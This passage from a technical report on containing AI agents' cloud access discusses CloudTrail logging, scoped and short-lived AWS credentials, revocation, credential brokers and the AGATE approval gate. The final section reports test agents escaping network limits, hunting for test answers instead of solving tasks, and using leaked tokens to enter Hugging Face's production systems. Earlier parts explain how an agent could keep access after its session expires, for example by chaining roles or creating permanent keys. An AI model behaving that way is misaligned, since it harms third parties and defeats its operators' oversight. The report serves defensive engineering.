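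Turning on data events would close that gap, but the search would still cover only one session. If the script had used Alice's saved profile, the log would list the entries under her name, and a search for run 412's session would miss them. The search also leaves out everything the agent did with credentials for other companies' services. An agent can do as much damage with a GitHub or Railway token as with an AWS role, and each provider's log needs a separate search, often with fewer labels to search by.

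Both lists also omit the work inside the new servers, which in the invented run was the whole point of the task.

It is hard to say how often matching fails in practice. Of the 50 papers Chen and colleagues reviewed on agent security and related engineering, 11 were about attacks and 12 about defences, but only three were audits and two were about operations. The AWS documents explain where each label should appear but don't measure how often it does.

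Operators can measure part of this themselves with a short script that starts a labelled session and sends one harmless request of each kind the agent is likely to use: a direct command, a file upload, a small template, a Lambda function and a call through the MCP server. An hour later, the operator can check which requests appear in the log and which labels they carry. The script takes an afternoon to write and is best rerun whenever someone changes the trail's settings or the agent's tools.

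## How much do scoped, short-lived credentials limit?

Operators can use CloudTrail to see what an agent did, but only after AWS has received the request. A limited credential can make a harmful request fail even if nobody is watching. Operators can limit a credential's *scope* (the operations it allows and the resources it covers) and its *lifetime* (how long it works). These limits prevent different kinds of damage, although security advice tends to recommend "scoped, short-lived credentials" as a single remedy. A short lifetime prevents less damage than people often assume.

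### How AWS issues a temporary credential

AWS issues temporary credentials through its Security Token Service (STS), usually in response to an `AssumeRole` request. Every role has a trust policy, which lists who may assume it, and a permissions policy, which sets what they can do afterwards. For an agent run, the exchange works like this:

1. The launcher signs an `AssumeRole` request with its own credentials. The request names the role and the session, and can include a lifetime and a session policy (an extra limit for this session only).
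2. AWS checks that the trust policy accepts the launcher.
3. STS returns a key ID, a secret key and a session token, along with their expiry time.
4. The launcher gives these to the agent.
5. AWS checks the session's permissions every time the agent sends a request, and rejects all requests after the expiry time.

A session lasts one hour by default. According to AWS's *AssumeRole*, the caller can request any length from 15 minutes to the role's maximum, which an administrator sets between 1 and 12 hours. A request for a longer session fails. A caller that is already using a role can get at most one hour, whatever the new role's maximum. This one-hour limit applies to many launchers, because they run on a cloud server or the developer signed in through a company login.

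An agent that works overnight may need a new session every hour. If the launcher renews the session automatically, the agent has access for as long as it runs, and expiry mainly protects against someone later using a stolen copy of the credentials. If a person has to approve each renewal, expiry also limits the agent, but someone has to be awake during the night to give approval.

In December 2026, AWS previewed a feature that gives each agent its own identity instead of a role shared with other programs. *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026) reports that AWS's Security Token Service (STS) compares a program's actual environment with a template before issuing a credential. The credential is either a signed token that lasts up to an hour or a certificate that lasts 12 hours by default and can be set to last as little as one hour. The preview's built-in support covers AWS's Kubernetes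 service and its agent-hosting service, but not agents that run on a developer's laptop.

Giving an agent a separate identity also does little to narrow its access. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* points out that an agent running under a broad role can still do everything the role allows. The article quotes AWS's goal of giving an agent "no more access than the person it's working for". That limit is generous, because Jer Crane was entitled to delete PocketOS's production database and an agent working for him could have deleted it while staying within the limit.

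### How AWS combines the limits

Up to four kinds of policy can limit what an agent's session may do:

- **The role's permissions policy (R)** grants permissions to everyone who assumes the role.
- **The session policy (S)** applies to one session. The launcher attaches it when it calls `AssumeRole`.
- **The permission boundary (B)** is a ceiling on the role. A security team can attach one so that the role stays within it even if a developer later widens the role's own policy.
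- **Organisation-wide policies (O)** come from AWS Organizations, which groups a company's accounts. Service control policies (SCPs) limit the principals in an account, and resource control policies limit access to its resources.

AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes how they combine. A request normally has to be inside every limit that exists, and an explicit denial in any policy overrides all permissions. If D stands for the explicitly denied requests, then:

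allowed requests = (R ∩ S ∩ B ∩ O) − D

The symbol ∩ means "in both". The formula omits any limit that nobody has set. Only the role's policy grants anything here, so adding a session policy, a boundary or an SCP can only shrink the result. According to AWS's *SCP syntax*, an SCP limits even a user who has the standard administrator policy.

Suppose a role called AgentTest allows every EC2 operation in every region and nothing else. A developer wants an agent to test a program on small servers in Ireland, so the launcher attaches a session policy with two statements:

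- The "Allow" statement permits launching, listing and terminating servers (`ec2:RunInstances`, `ec2:DescribeInstances` and `ec2:TerminateInstances`), but only if the requested region is `eu-west-1`, which is Ireland.
- The "Deny" statement refuses `ec2:RunInstances` for any `instance` resource whose type is not `t2.micro`.

The "Deny" statement comes from an SCP in AWS's *Example SCPs for Amazon Elastic Compute Cloud (Amazon EC2)*. It covers only the `instance` resource because a launch also involves a disk image and a network, which have no instance type. If the statement covered every resource, AWS would treat the missing type as "not t2.micro" and refuse every launch.

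| Request | Role policy | Session policy | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch a t2.micro in Ireland | Allows | Allows | Succeeds |
| Launch an m8g.12xlarge in Ireland | Allows | Explicitly denies | Fails |
| Launch a t2.micro in Virginia | Allows | Does not allow | Fails |
| Change a server's type in Ireland | Allows | Does not allow | Fails |
| Delete a storage bucket | Does not allow | Does not allow | Fails |

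Adding bucket deletion to the session policy would not change the last result, because the role doesn't allow it. The policies can also have no allowed actions in common. If the company had a service control policy (SCP) that restricted the account to Frankfurt, this agent couldn't launch anything, even though each policy looks sensible by itself.

It is easy to limit which server types an agent can launch but overlook its ability to change the type later. Instruqt, a platform for hands-on software training, advises customers who limit instance types to restrict `ModifyInstanceAttribute`, which can change a server's type, as well as `RunInstances`, which launches it. Otherwise an agent could launch a small server, stop it and restart it as a larger one. AWS's sample service control policy (SCP) restricts only the launch.

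#### Limits on number and cost

The session policy above limits the size of each server but not the number of servers. The agent could launch a hundred t2.micros, in one request or in a hundred. An IAM policy can't express "no more than five servers" or "no more than $50", because AWS checks each request without adding up the earlier ones. AWS has separate quotas on how much computing an account can run in each region, but everyone using the account shares them.

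Newer products address part of this. Amazon Bedrock Gateway, in limited preview, lets a company set a dollar limit on AI model use for each user, group or role, and blocks requests above the limit before they reach a model, according to KBY Technologies. Such a limit might have prevented the agency's $14,000 Bedrock bill, but it doesn't cover spending on servers. *AI Agent Authorization Beyond Authentication* (McDaniel, 2026) describes AWS Dogwood, which adds "stateful" authorization for agents, meaning that a decision can depend on what happened before. In principle, such a system could stop an agent from deploying the same template twice.

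#### When a resource's own policy grants access

Some resources, such as storage buckets, have their own access policies, which can grant access beyond what a session policy allows. Within one account, permission from either the role or the bucket is normally enough. According to AWS (2025), the session policy still limits access if the bucket's policy names the role. But if the bucket's policy names the session itself, the agent can use the bucket even though the session policy doesn't mention it. The same happens if the bucket's policy is open to everyone on the condition that they are using a particular role.

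Leaving a bucket out of a session policy therefore doesn't reliably protect it, but explicitly denying access does, because an explicit denial overrides permissions from every source. A session policy can include such a denial, but AWS limits the policy to 2,048 characters. The example above takes only a few hundred in AWS's policy format, but a long list of forbidden buckets could easily exceed the limit.

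### Which limits would have stopped DN42 and PocketOS?

The DN42 agent deployed servers with 48 processors each, so the session policy above would have blocked all of them. It would also have blocked deploying them through CloudFormation, unless CloudFormation had a service role with wider permissions. An SCP that denied large servers would have blocked them even then.

InfoQ recommends running each agent in a separate account with such an SCP, and argues that this would have turned the DN42 incident into a blocked request. That seems right for the large servers, but the agent could still have created the load balancers and Lambda functions, and it could have tried again with small servers. It would have needed 240 t2.micros, which have one processor each, to match the processor count of a single copy of its template. A hobbyist would also have to set up a second account, because SCPs don't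 apply to an organisation's management account.

A one-hour lifetime would have limited the agent much less. The agent could have deployed its first copy within minutes, and that copy's servers would have kept running after the session expired. Expiry would have prevented the copies it deployed later, unless something renewed the session. A restriction to one region would probably have made no difference, since a single region has room for many copies of the template.

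A token that could only manage domains would have been enough for PocketOS, but Railway's ordinary tokens limited where they could be used but not which actions they allowed.

A short lifetime does not stop an agent with a valid token from carrying out a nine-second deletion, since even AWS's shortest session lasts 15 minutes. But the PocketOS agent used an old token that somebody had left in a file. If the token had expired an hour after its creation, it would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. Months can pass between a credential's creation and its misuse, so a short lifetime can help even if the misuse itself takes only seconds.

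Replacing stored tokens is harder when several companies are involved. AWS can issue short-lived signed tokens that prove a program's AWS identity to outside services, so the program doesn't need a permanent key for each one. Each outside service has to accept these tokens and still decides what they permit. They might have let PocketOS avoid leaving a key in a file, but a provider that gave every valid token full access would still have accepted the deletion.

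### What continues after the session expires

When a session expires, AWS rejects new requests made with that session's credentials, but it doesn't stop or reverse what the session has already done. A rented server keeps running, a deleted disk stays deleted, and a scheduled job still runs on schedule.

Some of these effects are also new sources of access. If the agent launches a server with a role attached, AWS keeps supplying the server with fresh credentials for that role for as long as it runs, so a program on the server can keep sending requests for months after a 15-minute session ends. A scheduled Lambda function can do the same without a server.

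A session with enough IAM permissions can also create a user with a permanent access key, which keeps working after the session expires. The agent could also edit a role's trust policy to let in someone from another account, or a bucket's policy to make its files public. It might do any of these things innocently, for instance creating a key because a nightly backup needs a credential that will still work tomorrow.

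AWS doesn't let a session from `AssumeRole` call `GetSessionToken` or `GetFederationToken`, which can issue credentials that last up to 36 hours. When an agent uses one role to assume another, AWS caps the new session at one hour, but it doesn't cap the total time across a chain of sessions. If two roles trust each other, an agent can switch between them every hour and keep its access indefinitely.

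### Revoking a session early

An operator who notices a problem doesn't have to wait for the session to expire. The credentials stay valid until then, but AWS checks their permissions at each request, so the operator can take away everything they allow. This is why AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that issued credentials "cannot be revoked", while another AWS page gives instructions for revoking them.

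AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that does this. The button attaches a policy to the role that denies every action to any session that began before a given time. AWS sets that time about 30 seconds in the future, to catch sessions that start while the new policy is still spreading through its systems. Sessions that begin later are unaffected, so if the launcher renews the agent's session automatically, the agent could be working again within a minute. The operator should therefore stop the launcher first.

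The button also cuts off everyone else who is using the role. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains how to stop a single run instead, by denying requests that carry the run's source identity, such as `alice.run-0412`. A denial attached to the first role doesn't apply after the agent assumes the second, so the operator has to attach it to each role or put it in an SCP.

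AWS warns that policy changes may take a few minutes to take effect, and an agent can send thousands of requests in that time. Removing permissions from the role may also leave some access in place, because a bucket's own policy can still grant it. An explicit denial avoids this.

Permanent keys are the more serious gap. The revocation policy checks when the temporary credential was issued, and requests signed with a permanent key don't include an issue time. If an agent has created a user with an access key, revoking all of the role's sessions leaves that key working. The operator has to search CloudTrail for new users, keys and roles and disable each one.

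### Permissions to withhold

Expiry can only end an agent's access if the session was unable to create access that lasts longer. An administrator should therefore withhold the following, or restrict them tightly:

- **Creating users, access keys or passwords** (`iam:CreateUser`, `iam:CreateAccessKey`, `iam:CreateLoginProfile`), because the results don't expire by themselves.
- **Changing roles** (`iam:PutRolePolicy`, `iam:AttachRolePolicy`, `iam:UpdateAssumeRolePolicy`), because the agent could widen its own permissions or let somebody else in.
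- **Attaching roles to servers and functions** (`iam:PassRole`), except for specific roles with few permissions.
- **Assuming other roles** (`sts:AssumeRole`), except for those the task needs.
- **Changing who can use a resource** (for example `s3:PutBucketPolicy`), because the new access remains after the session.

The session policy in the example leaves out all of these, and so does the AgentTest role behind it. Expiry therefore limits the agent's AWS credentials, but the servers it launched keep running. An agent whose job is to launch servers needs `ec2:RunInstances`, so something outside the session has to delete the servers, such as a scheduled cleanup program with its own credentials.

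Some agents have to create roles, for example when they set up a new service. An administrator can allow this on the condition that every new role has a particular permission boundary. The condition is necessary because a boundary on the agent's own role doesn't automatically apply to roles the agent creates. An SCP covers every new user and role in the account from the start, so it is the best limit to rely on if an agent might have found a way round the others. But AWS's *Service control policy examples* describes SCPs as coarse-grained guardrails. A rule against creating access keys, for example, would also affect people in that account.

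### How much unneeded permission do developers grant?

Most of this advice is old. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) is the best recent measurement of whether developers follow it. It covers 789 open-source applications built from a total of 1,293 Lambda functions. The paper's tool, PrivLess, reads an application's source code and lists the AWS requests that each function can make. It then looks up the permissions those requests need and compares them with those the developer granted.

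PrivLess found excess permissions in 376 applications, or 47.7%. The average application had 683.37 permissions and needed 2.40. (The paper's introduction gives averages of 418.75 and 1.55 without explaining the difference.) The researchers calculate that developers could remove 99.65% of the permissions they had granted.

Nearly all of that figure comes from 184 applications whose developers had used a wildcard, such as `s3:*`, which grants every operation in the storage service. Those applications averaged 2,877.62 permissions each, while the other 605 averaged 14.72, so the wildcard group held about 98% of all the permissions in the study. The medians, 9 granted and 1 needed, better describe a typical application. That gap is still wide, but far smaller than 285 to 1.

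What the extra permissions allow matters more than their number. In one of the researchers' examples, a task-management program has five functions that share a policy with six database permissions. Each function needs only one, but the shared policy also lets the function that lists tasks delete them. Of the 789 applications, 699 used a single policy for all their functions.

Yeboah-Duako and Datta also looked for permissions that could help an intruder gain further access, such as `iam:PassRole`. They found them in 93 applications, but only 19 of those needed them. (The paper gives the share as 18.8%, but 93 out of 789 is about 12%.) Another 12 applications had permissions that can be used to hide an intrusion, such as by switching off CloudTrail, and none needed them. These shares are smaller than the headline figures suggest, but a single such permission can let an intruder keep access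 after the session expires.

#### Testing the smaller policies

PrivLess might label a permission unnecessary because it failed to detect the code that uses it. To check, Yeboah-Duako and Datta ran applications with both the original and the reduced policy. They chose five applications, but one failed to deploy, leaving four with 31 functions in total. They report that the reduced policy preserved the behaviour of 29 functions on LocalStack, a program that imitates AWS, and 21 on AWS itself.

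The researchers blame the reduced policy for only one failure, in which the code called AWS through a third-party library and PrivLess didn't detect the call. Most of the other missing results come from an application that they couldn't deploy on AWS. But they count a function as preserved if it fails in the same way under both policies. Excluding those functions, the number shown to work on AWS with the reduced policy falls from 21 to 15. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the researchers chose the applications as case studies of excess permissions rather than at random.

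#### Do the findings apply to agents?

The study didn't include AI agents, and its method wouldn't work on most of them. PrivLess lists a function's requests by analysing its code before it runs, but a coding agent writes its commands during the run. An operator could instead build a policy from the CloudTrail entries of several trial runs. Yeboah-Duako and Datta point out that policies based on logs omit permissions needed by code that didn't run. This is a bigger problem with an agent, because it may solve the same task differently next time.

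Even so, the study gives reason to doubt that developers will set permissions carefully. Many granted far more than their programs needed, although they could have worked out exactly what was required. Developers who can't predict an agent's needs seem unlikely to be stricter, particularly as many let the agent use their own administrator role. The open-source sample might exaggerate the problem, since people may take less care with a demonstration project than with a company's live systems.

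The same amount of excess permission is probably riskier for an agent than for a Lambda function. An unneeded permission on a Lambda function usually goes unused unless someone breaks in or the code changes, whereas an agent can use one during ordinary work, as the PocketOS agent did.

### Setting permissions when nobody knows what the agent will need

Least privilege is the principle of giving a program only the permissions it needs. This is hard to apply to an agent because nobody knows in advance which permissions it will need. An agent asked to find out why a website is slow may need to read logs, inspect a database, or restart a server, and it decides which only after seeing the results of earlier commands. If its permissions are too narrow, it fails partway through the task. Each time this happens, the developer adds a permission, and seldom removes any.

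AWS accepts that an agent's requests can't be predicted. It proposes that administrators assume the agent will use every permission it has and ask how much damage would be acceptable, rather than what the agent needs. An agent could then have full control of a test account, where the worst outcome is a lost day of work, but only read access to production.

Giving an agent credentials that can't reach valuable resources works well where the company can keep those resources separate. It would have worked for PocketOS, whose agent was supposed to be working in staging. A company can also set these limits in advance, because it usually knows which databases it must not lose even if it can't predict what the agent will try.

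Limiting a credential's permissions works less well when the useful request and the harmful one are the same operation. An agent that cleans up old disks has to be able to delete disks. Read access can also be risky. AWS's sample code for agents limits a session with `ReadOnlyAccess`, a ready-made policy that allows reading across most services. That session couldn't delete a disk or launch a server, but a hidden instruction could still lead the agent to copy private files and send them elsewhere. The provider can also change a ready-made policy without the customer doing anything. Yeboah-Duako and Datta recount that in December 2021, AWS accidentally added permission to read stored files to a policy for its own support staff.

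For companies that write their own agents, AWS recommends a separate session policy for each tool call. Before the agent uses a tool, the code requests a new session that grants only the permissions the tool requires. This suits a tool that does one thing, such as looking up an order, but does little to limit a shell, which could require any AWS operation. A coding agent therefore needs a policy for the whole task, set before it starts. Permission boundaries and SCPs still apply to the agent's shell commands, unlike rules that depend on the agent using an AWS-run MCP server.

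Tags can restrict an agent to deleting its own run's disks, even if the administrator doesn't know how many it will create or when it will delete them. The launcher can attach a session tag such as `run=0412`, and the role's policy can allow deletion only if the disk has the same tag. The policy also has to require the agent to tag each disk when creating it and forbid it from tagging existing ones, or the agent could mark someone else's disk as its own. In the invented run from the previous section, `tidy.py` could then have deleted the run's own disks, but its attempt to delete anyone else's would have failed.

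## Should the agent hold the credential, or should a broker use it for the agent?

An agent that holds a credential, even a narrow one, can copy it into a log, a public repository or a message to an attacker. *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of an agent deployment in healthcare, reports keys in shell start-up files, project settings and configuration files that any user of the machine could read.

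A *credential broker* keeps the real credential outside the sandbox. The agent sends its requests through the broker, which checks each one, adds the credential, forwards the request and passes back the reply. It can also record both. Cloudflare (2026) added this feature to its hosted sandboxes in April. (AWS's MCP server, which labels agents' requests, isn't a broker in this sense, because the agent's client still signs with the developer's credentials.)

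### A request with an API key

Many services accept a *bearer token*, a key that gives access to anyone who sends it. Infisical's *Agent Proxy* describes a broker for such keys, using the payment company Stripe as its example. Infisical makes software for storing secrets, and its *Security & Architecture* page fills in the details. A call to Stripe works like this:

1. A wrapper program starts the agent and directs its web traffic to the broker. It also tells the agent's programs to trust certificates that the broker issues.
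2. The agent sends a request to `api.stripe.com` with no key or a dummy one. A separate short-lived token identifies the agent to the broker.
3. The broker checks that token and looks up which services the agent may use.
4. The broker presents its own certificate for `api.stripe.com`, so it can decrypt the request.
5. It adds the real Stripe key and sends the request to Stripe over a new encrypted connection.
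6. Stripe replies to the broker, which passes the reply to the agent.

Stripe receives an ordinary request. The agent holds one secret, its token for the broker, but can't use it to retrieve the Stripe key. To use a stolen token, a thief would also have to reach the broker, which Infisical advises customers to keep on a private network.

Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a similar broker on the developer's own computer. The sandbox contains only a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`, and the broker overwrites the header that should contain the key. There are exceptions, such as some third-party agents that store the real token in the sandbox when a developer logs in from inside it.

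### AWS requests need a new signature

This swap doesn't work for AWS, because the request contains a signature instead of the secret key. The signature covers the request's method, path, parameters and main headers, along with a hash of its body. AWS gives four steps for deriving the signing key, each using the result of the one before:

signing key = HMAC(HMAC(HMAC(HMAC("AWS4" + secret key, date), region), service), "aws4_request")

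HMAC is a hash function that takes a key and a message, so nobody can reproduce the result without the key. A signature made with a dummy key is wrong, and replacing the dummy key with the real one afterwards doesn't correct it. The broker has to sign the request again, as Varlock's *AWS SigV4 Plugin* explains.

NVIDIA's *AWS SigV4 Credential Signing* describes how OpenShell, the company's software for running agents in sandboxes, does this. Applied to the server launch from the start of the report, the steps would be:

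1. The developer sets both AWS keys in the sandbox to the word `placeholder`.
2. The CLI builds the launch request and signs it with the placeholder.
3. The broker decrypts the request, checks it against the sandbox's network rules and removes the useless signature.
4. It reads the region from the host name and the service from its own settings, then signs the request with the real key.
5. AWS checks the new signature and the permissions of the real principal, and launches the server.
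6. The broker passes the reply, with the instance ID, back to the CLI.

To include the body in the signature, the broker has to hold all of it in memory, and OpenShell rejects bodies over 10 mebibytes in this mode. For large uploads, OpenShell can sign the headers without the body. It doesn't support uploads in which the client signs each chunk separately.

The real key can be temporary too. OpenShell can obtain and renew credentials through `AssumeRole`, so the lifetime and session-policy limits still apply. A broker that requests the session could also label it with the run's number.

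### Network proxies and tool gateways

The brokers from Infisical, Docker and NVIDIA are network proxies that work with ordinary programs and filter requests by properties such as host, method and path. One of NVIDIA's sample rules permits only `POST` requests to `/model/*/invoke` on Bedrock, so the agent can run AI models there but do nothing else. Another lets `curl` read from GitHub's API but not write to it.

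Such rules work poorly for EC2. In AWS's example of a signed EC2 request, the path is `/` and the operation is in a parameter, `Action=DescribeInstances`, so a rule that checks only the method and path can't distinguish listing servers from launching them. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, offers a similar AWS-signing proxy that doesn't allow path conditions on its AWS rules. The limits on what the agent can do then have to come from the role whose credentials the broker uses.

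A *tool gateway* instead gives the agent a list of named operations. In the AgentCore setup that Ellin describes, two users ask their agents to update the same order. The policy lets only order administrators use `update_order_tool`. The first user isn't an administrator, so that user's agent gets an error and the function behind the tool never runs. The second user is an administrator, and the update goes through.

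Whoever writes a tool decides what the agent can vary. A tool called `start_test_server` could fix the server type and start at most two servers per run. An IAM policy can't express the per-run limit. If that had been the DN42 agent's only tool, its owner would have paid for two small servers.

| | Network proxy | Tool gateway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the agent can request | Anything the rules and the credential allow | Only operations that have a tool |
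| Existing programs such as the AWS CLI | Work, usually with placeholder keys | Need a replacement tool |
| Needs to decrypt the agent's traffic | Yes | No |
| Natural log entry | Method and address | Tool name and arguments |
| Main setup work | Certificates and host rules | Code for every tool |

Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) propose a mixture of the two in *CapSeal*. Their broker accepts web requests only if they fit a predefined form, and it runs remote-login commands itself. They have built a prototype and planned an evaluation.

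A coding agent usually needs a proxy, since nobody can write a tool for every command it might run. A company could still add a gateway for dangerous operations. The role behind the proxy would have no permission to delete anything, so the agent would have to use a deletion tool with stricter checks.

### What the broker's log adds

The broker's log can fill some gaps in both CloudTrail and the local trace. For example, a broker that handles storage requests can record a script's file upload even if the script prints only "done" and CloudTrail's data events are off. The broker can also record requests to AWS, GitHub and Stripe in one log, including any it refused.

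One sample log entry in NVIDIA's *Sandbox Logging* gives the program and process number, `/usr/bin/curl(58)`, and the host the program contacted. Another records a refused `POST` to the GitHub address for creating repositories. An operator can use the process number to find the same program in a system-call trace. But these short entries don't include the reply, so a similar entry for a server launch would lack the instance ID. An operator who wants that ID, or AWS's own request ID, needs a broker that saves replies.

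OpenShell also assigns an ID to each request it inspects and returns the ID in a header. A wrapper around the agent's tools can save this ID and use it to match the local trace to the broker's log. NVIDIA's *OCSF JSON Export* warns that the ID is "not proof of identity, authorization or downstream execution".

The same page calls log collection "best-effort". If the queue for console output fills up, OpenShell drops new lines rather than delaying the agent. It also keeps only three daily log files unless an operator copies them elsewhere. A missing entry is therefore weak evidence that the agent sent nothing.

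A broker's log is independent only if the agent can't edit it. NVIDIA's *Sandbox Logging* page describes the log files as inside the sandbox, while its *OCSF JSON Export* page describes them as in a separate file system that commands in the sandbox can't read. The second page covers a newer version of the log format, so the files have probably moved. An operator should check where their version stores them.

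The broker also makes it easy to cut off one agent. Infisical's broker checks each active agent's permissions every 60 seconds by default and stops adding credentials for any agent whose permissions an administrator has withdrawn. Other agents can keep using the same key, whereas AWS's button for revoking a role's sessions cuts off every agent with a session under that role.

### Requests the broker allows

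In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a broker made by their own company, Corvic AI. From inside the sandbox, they searched the environment variables and 12 common locations for credential files. They also sent requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and tried to get credentials from the cloud machine hosting the sandbox. All 16 checks passed. They found no secrets, and a call to GitHub through the broker worked.

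Nearly all of these checks tested whether the credential stayed hidden. None tested whether an agent could do harm with a request the broker allowed, and Kenney and colleagues acknowledge that a broker does little to reduce that risk. They scored several risks by their own judgement, multiplying likelihood by impact. With the broker, the score for a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a credential with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15.

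That small reduction fits the PocketOS case. If a proxy had added the company's Railway token to every request, the agent could have deleted the database without searching for a token. But a gateway that offered only domain management would have had no tool for deleting volumes.

Allowed requests can also leak data. Docker's broker adds the GitHub token to requests for several GitHub addresses, including the one for Gist, where users publish snippets of text. An agent following a hidden instruction might post a private file there. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* warns that an agent can send data to any domain on the proxy's list.

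LangChain describes another easy mistake. A customer can attach a storage bucket to a sandbox as a read-only folder, but the agent can still change the bucket through AWS's API if the role permits it.

A remote service's reply to the broker can contain a new credential. One of NVIDIA's sample policies gives the sandbox full access to AWS's Security Token Service (STS), which issues temporary credentials. If the broker holds a permanent key, an agent could request temporary credentials through the broker and receive them inside the sandbox, unless something filters the reply. An administrator should leave STS out of the broker's rules unless the task needs it.

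If a customer has no rule for a host, Infisical by default forwards the agent's requests to it without adding a credential or changing anything, even if the agent has included its own key. The customer can block such hosts instead, but then has to write a rule for every website the agent needs.

The broker also has no control over what happens after the reply. If the agent launches a server, programs on that server can send requests to AWS without going through the broker.

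### AGATE: approvals and repeated requests

A person could approve risky requests, but agents can misuse a vague approval. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate in the harness that checks tool calls before they run and ties each approval to one exact request. The gate doesn't hold credentials, so it could work alongside a broker.

When a user approves a call, AGATE stores a hash of the tool's name and all its arguments. By default, the approval lasts 30 minutes and covers three uses. If the agent changes a recipient or an amount, the hash no longer matches and the agent needs a new approval. A document claiming that the user has already agreed doesn't count, because AGATE accepts approvals only from the harness. This would have helped PocketOS only a little, since a person who didn't recognize the volume ID could have approved the deletion by mistake.

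*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes going further by keeping the agent's keys in hardware and adding human approval for individual actions.

AGATE also keeps an *effect ledger*, which detects repeated requests. It groups file changes by path, web requests by host and path, and shell commands by their text after minor tidying. If a request that leaves the agent's permitted work area matches an earlier one, AGATE requires another approval, even if the earlier approval still has uses left.

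This might have stopped the DN42 agent from repeatedly deploying the same template. AGATE would have refused the second deployment because nobody was present to approve it. But if the agent had given each copy a new name, the commands would have differed and the ledger could have missed the repetition.

In the invented run of ten calls, Alice's agent launched a second server because the first command had timed out. If the two commands were the same, AGATE would have asked her about the second launch, and she could then have looked for the first server. The ledger wouldn't have shown whether that server existed. Zhang and colleagues state that "it is not a ledger of confirmed external effects".

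#### What the tests found

Zhang and colleagues ran 63 scenarios twice on each of two harnesses, or 252 runs in total. The business tools were simulations that recorded requests but changed nothing outside. For every scenario on both harnesses, the researchers rebuilt AGATE's record of events from its stored data and got the same result as the live version. This is good evidence that AGATE doesn't garble what it stores, but the check can't detect events that AGATE never observed. In the 53 scenarios with a list of expected steps, AGATE recorded 334 of 376 steps on one harness and 328 on the other.

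The evidence on blocking is weaker. The researchers ran twelve scenarios designed to get the agent to misuse a business tool, for example to issue refunds. On OpenCode, where AGATE could only record, calls matching the targeted action appeared in all twelve. On DeepSeek Harness, where AGATE could block, they appeared in two. In one of these, the call was a legitimate message. In the other, the agent changed a request that AGATE had refused, and the new version got through. The harnesses differed in other ways too, so the researchers don't attribute the whole gap to blocking.

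AGATE also refused at least one request in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, mostly because the agent was reusing text it had just read, as many file tasks require. The researchers didn't measure how many of those tasks failed as a result.

In an earlier test with a third harness, OpenClaw, something changed about 25 seconds after a tool finished, and AGATE did not record the change.

A broker can also record requests that AGATE misses. If the agent runs `python tidy.py`, AGATE checks that command but not the script's requests to AWS, which come later and from another program. A broker receives each of those requests and AWS's replies, so it would be a better place for an effect ledger. The ledger could then list the servers AWS had accepted requests to start, but it still couldn't show whether they booted.

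### What a broker costs

If the broker fails, the agent loses access to every service behind it. If this happens after the agent has launched ten servers but before it has deleted them, it can't delete them until the broker is back. Infisical recommends running several copies of its broker, but for up to a minute after someone replaces a key, some copies may still use the old one.

The broker is also an attractive target because its account must be able to read every secret it uses. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In 2024, the company found that someone had gained access to secrets its customers had stored, and it advised affected users to replace them.

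A network proxy also decrypts the traffic it changes. Anyone who controls the proxy can read the agent's requests and the replies, which may include customer records as well as keys. LangChain limits this by decrypting only traffic to hosts with a rule. A tool gateway doesn't intercept traffic, but it still handles the data that goes through its tools.

Some programs stop working or bypass the proxy. The web-request function built into Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript, ignores proxy settings by default, according to Anthropic. An operator can redirect its traffic at the network level, but it still has to trust the broker's certificate. LangChain lists several problems with its own proxy:

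- Google's client libraries can't find the placeholder credential, although Google's command-line tool can.
- Connections that use UDP, including the newer web protocol QUIC, don't get through.
- Encrypted web requests to a numerical address fail, because the proxy needs a host name.
- Database connections pass through unchanged, so the proxy can't add a database password for the agent.

The last of these matters most for an agent that works with production data, because either the password has to be in the sandbox or the operator has to provide a separate database tool.

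For a developer working alone on AWS, a one-hour session with a narrow role gives much of the protection of a broker with far less work. A broker is more useful for services whose keys never expire and can't be narrowed, and for companies that run many agents and would otherwise have to put a copy of each key in every sandbox.

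## What if the agent uses a credential nobody gave it?

Run labels, session policies and brokers all depend on the operator having issued the credential and being able to read the log of the account it opens. The PocketOS agent used a token it found in an unrelated file, but the token belonged to PocketOS, so the company could at least check its own Railway account. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing used credentials that strangers had left exposed on the internet, and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had logs of what the agents did there, and OpenAI had the records that identified the agents. The two companies took a week to find out that they were investigating the same incident.

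### The exposed credentials

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's technical report names two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that was responsible for most of the activity. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the open internet, but they got past its network restrictions. Some of them inferred that Hugging Face might host the test's solutions and went looking for them instead of solving the tasks. Many of the tasks may have been impossible, since 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's own testing.

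On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset. It confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, then posted the tokens where agents in other runs could read them. Agents also had a leaked credential for an account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. From 9 to 13 July they used that account to store files, including more credentials.

The limits described so far would not have restricted these 14 tokens, because their permissions came from the accounts of the people who had leaked them. Even if OpenAI had given every agent a one-hour session with a very narrow role, the tokens would have worked just as well.

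Leaked tokens also make the provider's log misleading, because it normally lists the requests under the names of people who had nothing to do with them. The sender's address didn't help Hugging Face much either, because the agents worked largely from a sandbox belonging to another cloud company's customer. OpenAI couldn't attach a run number to the tokens because it hadn't issued them.

### One intrusion, two investigations

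| Date (July 2026) | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | Agents enter production systems | |
| 13 | Staff cut off the agents' access | |
| 16 | The company discloses the intrusion | |
| 17 | | Staff ask Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | | An alert leads staff to investigate agents on OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 | Staff recognise credentials that OpenAI asks them to replace | Staff connect the two investigations |

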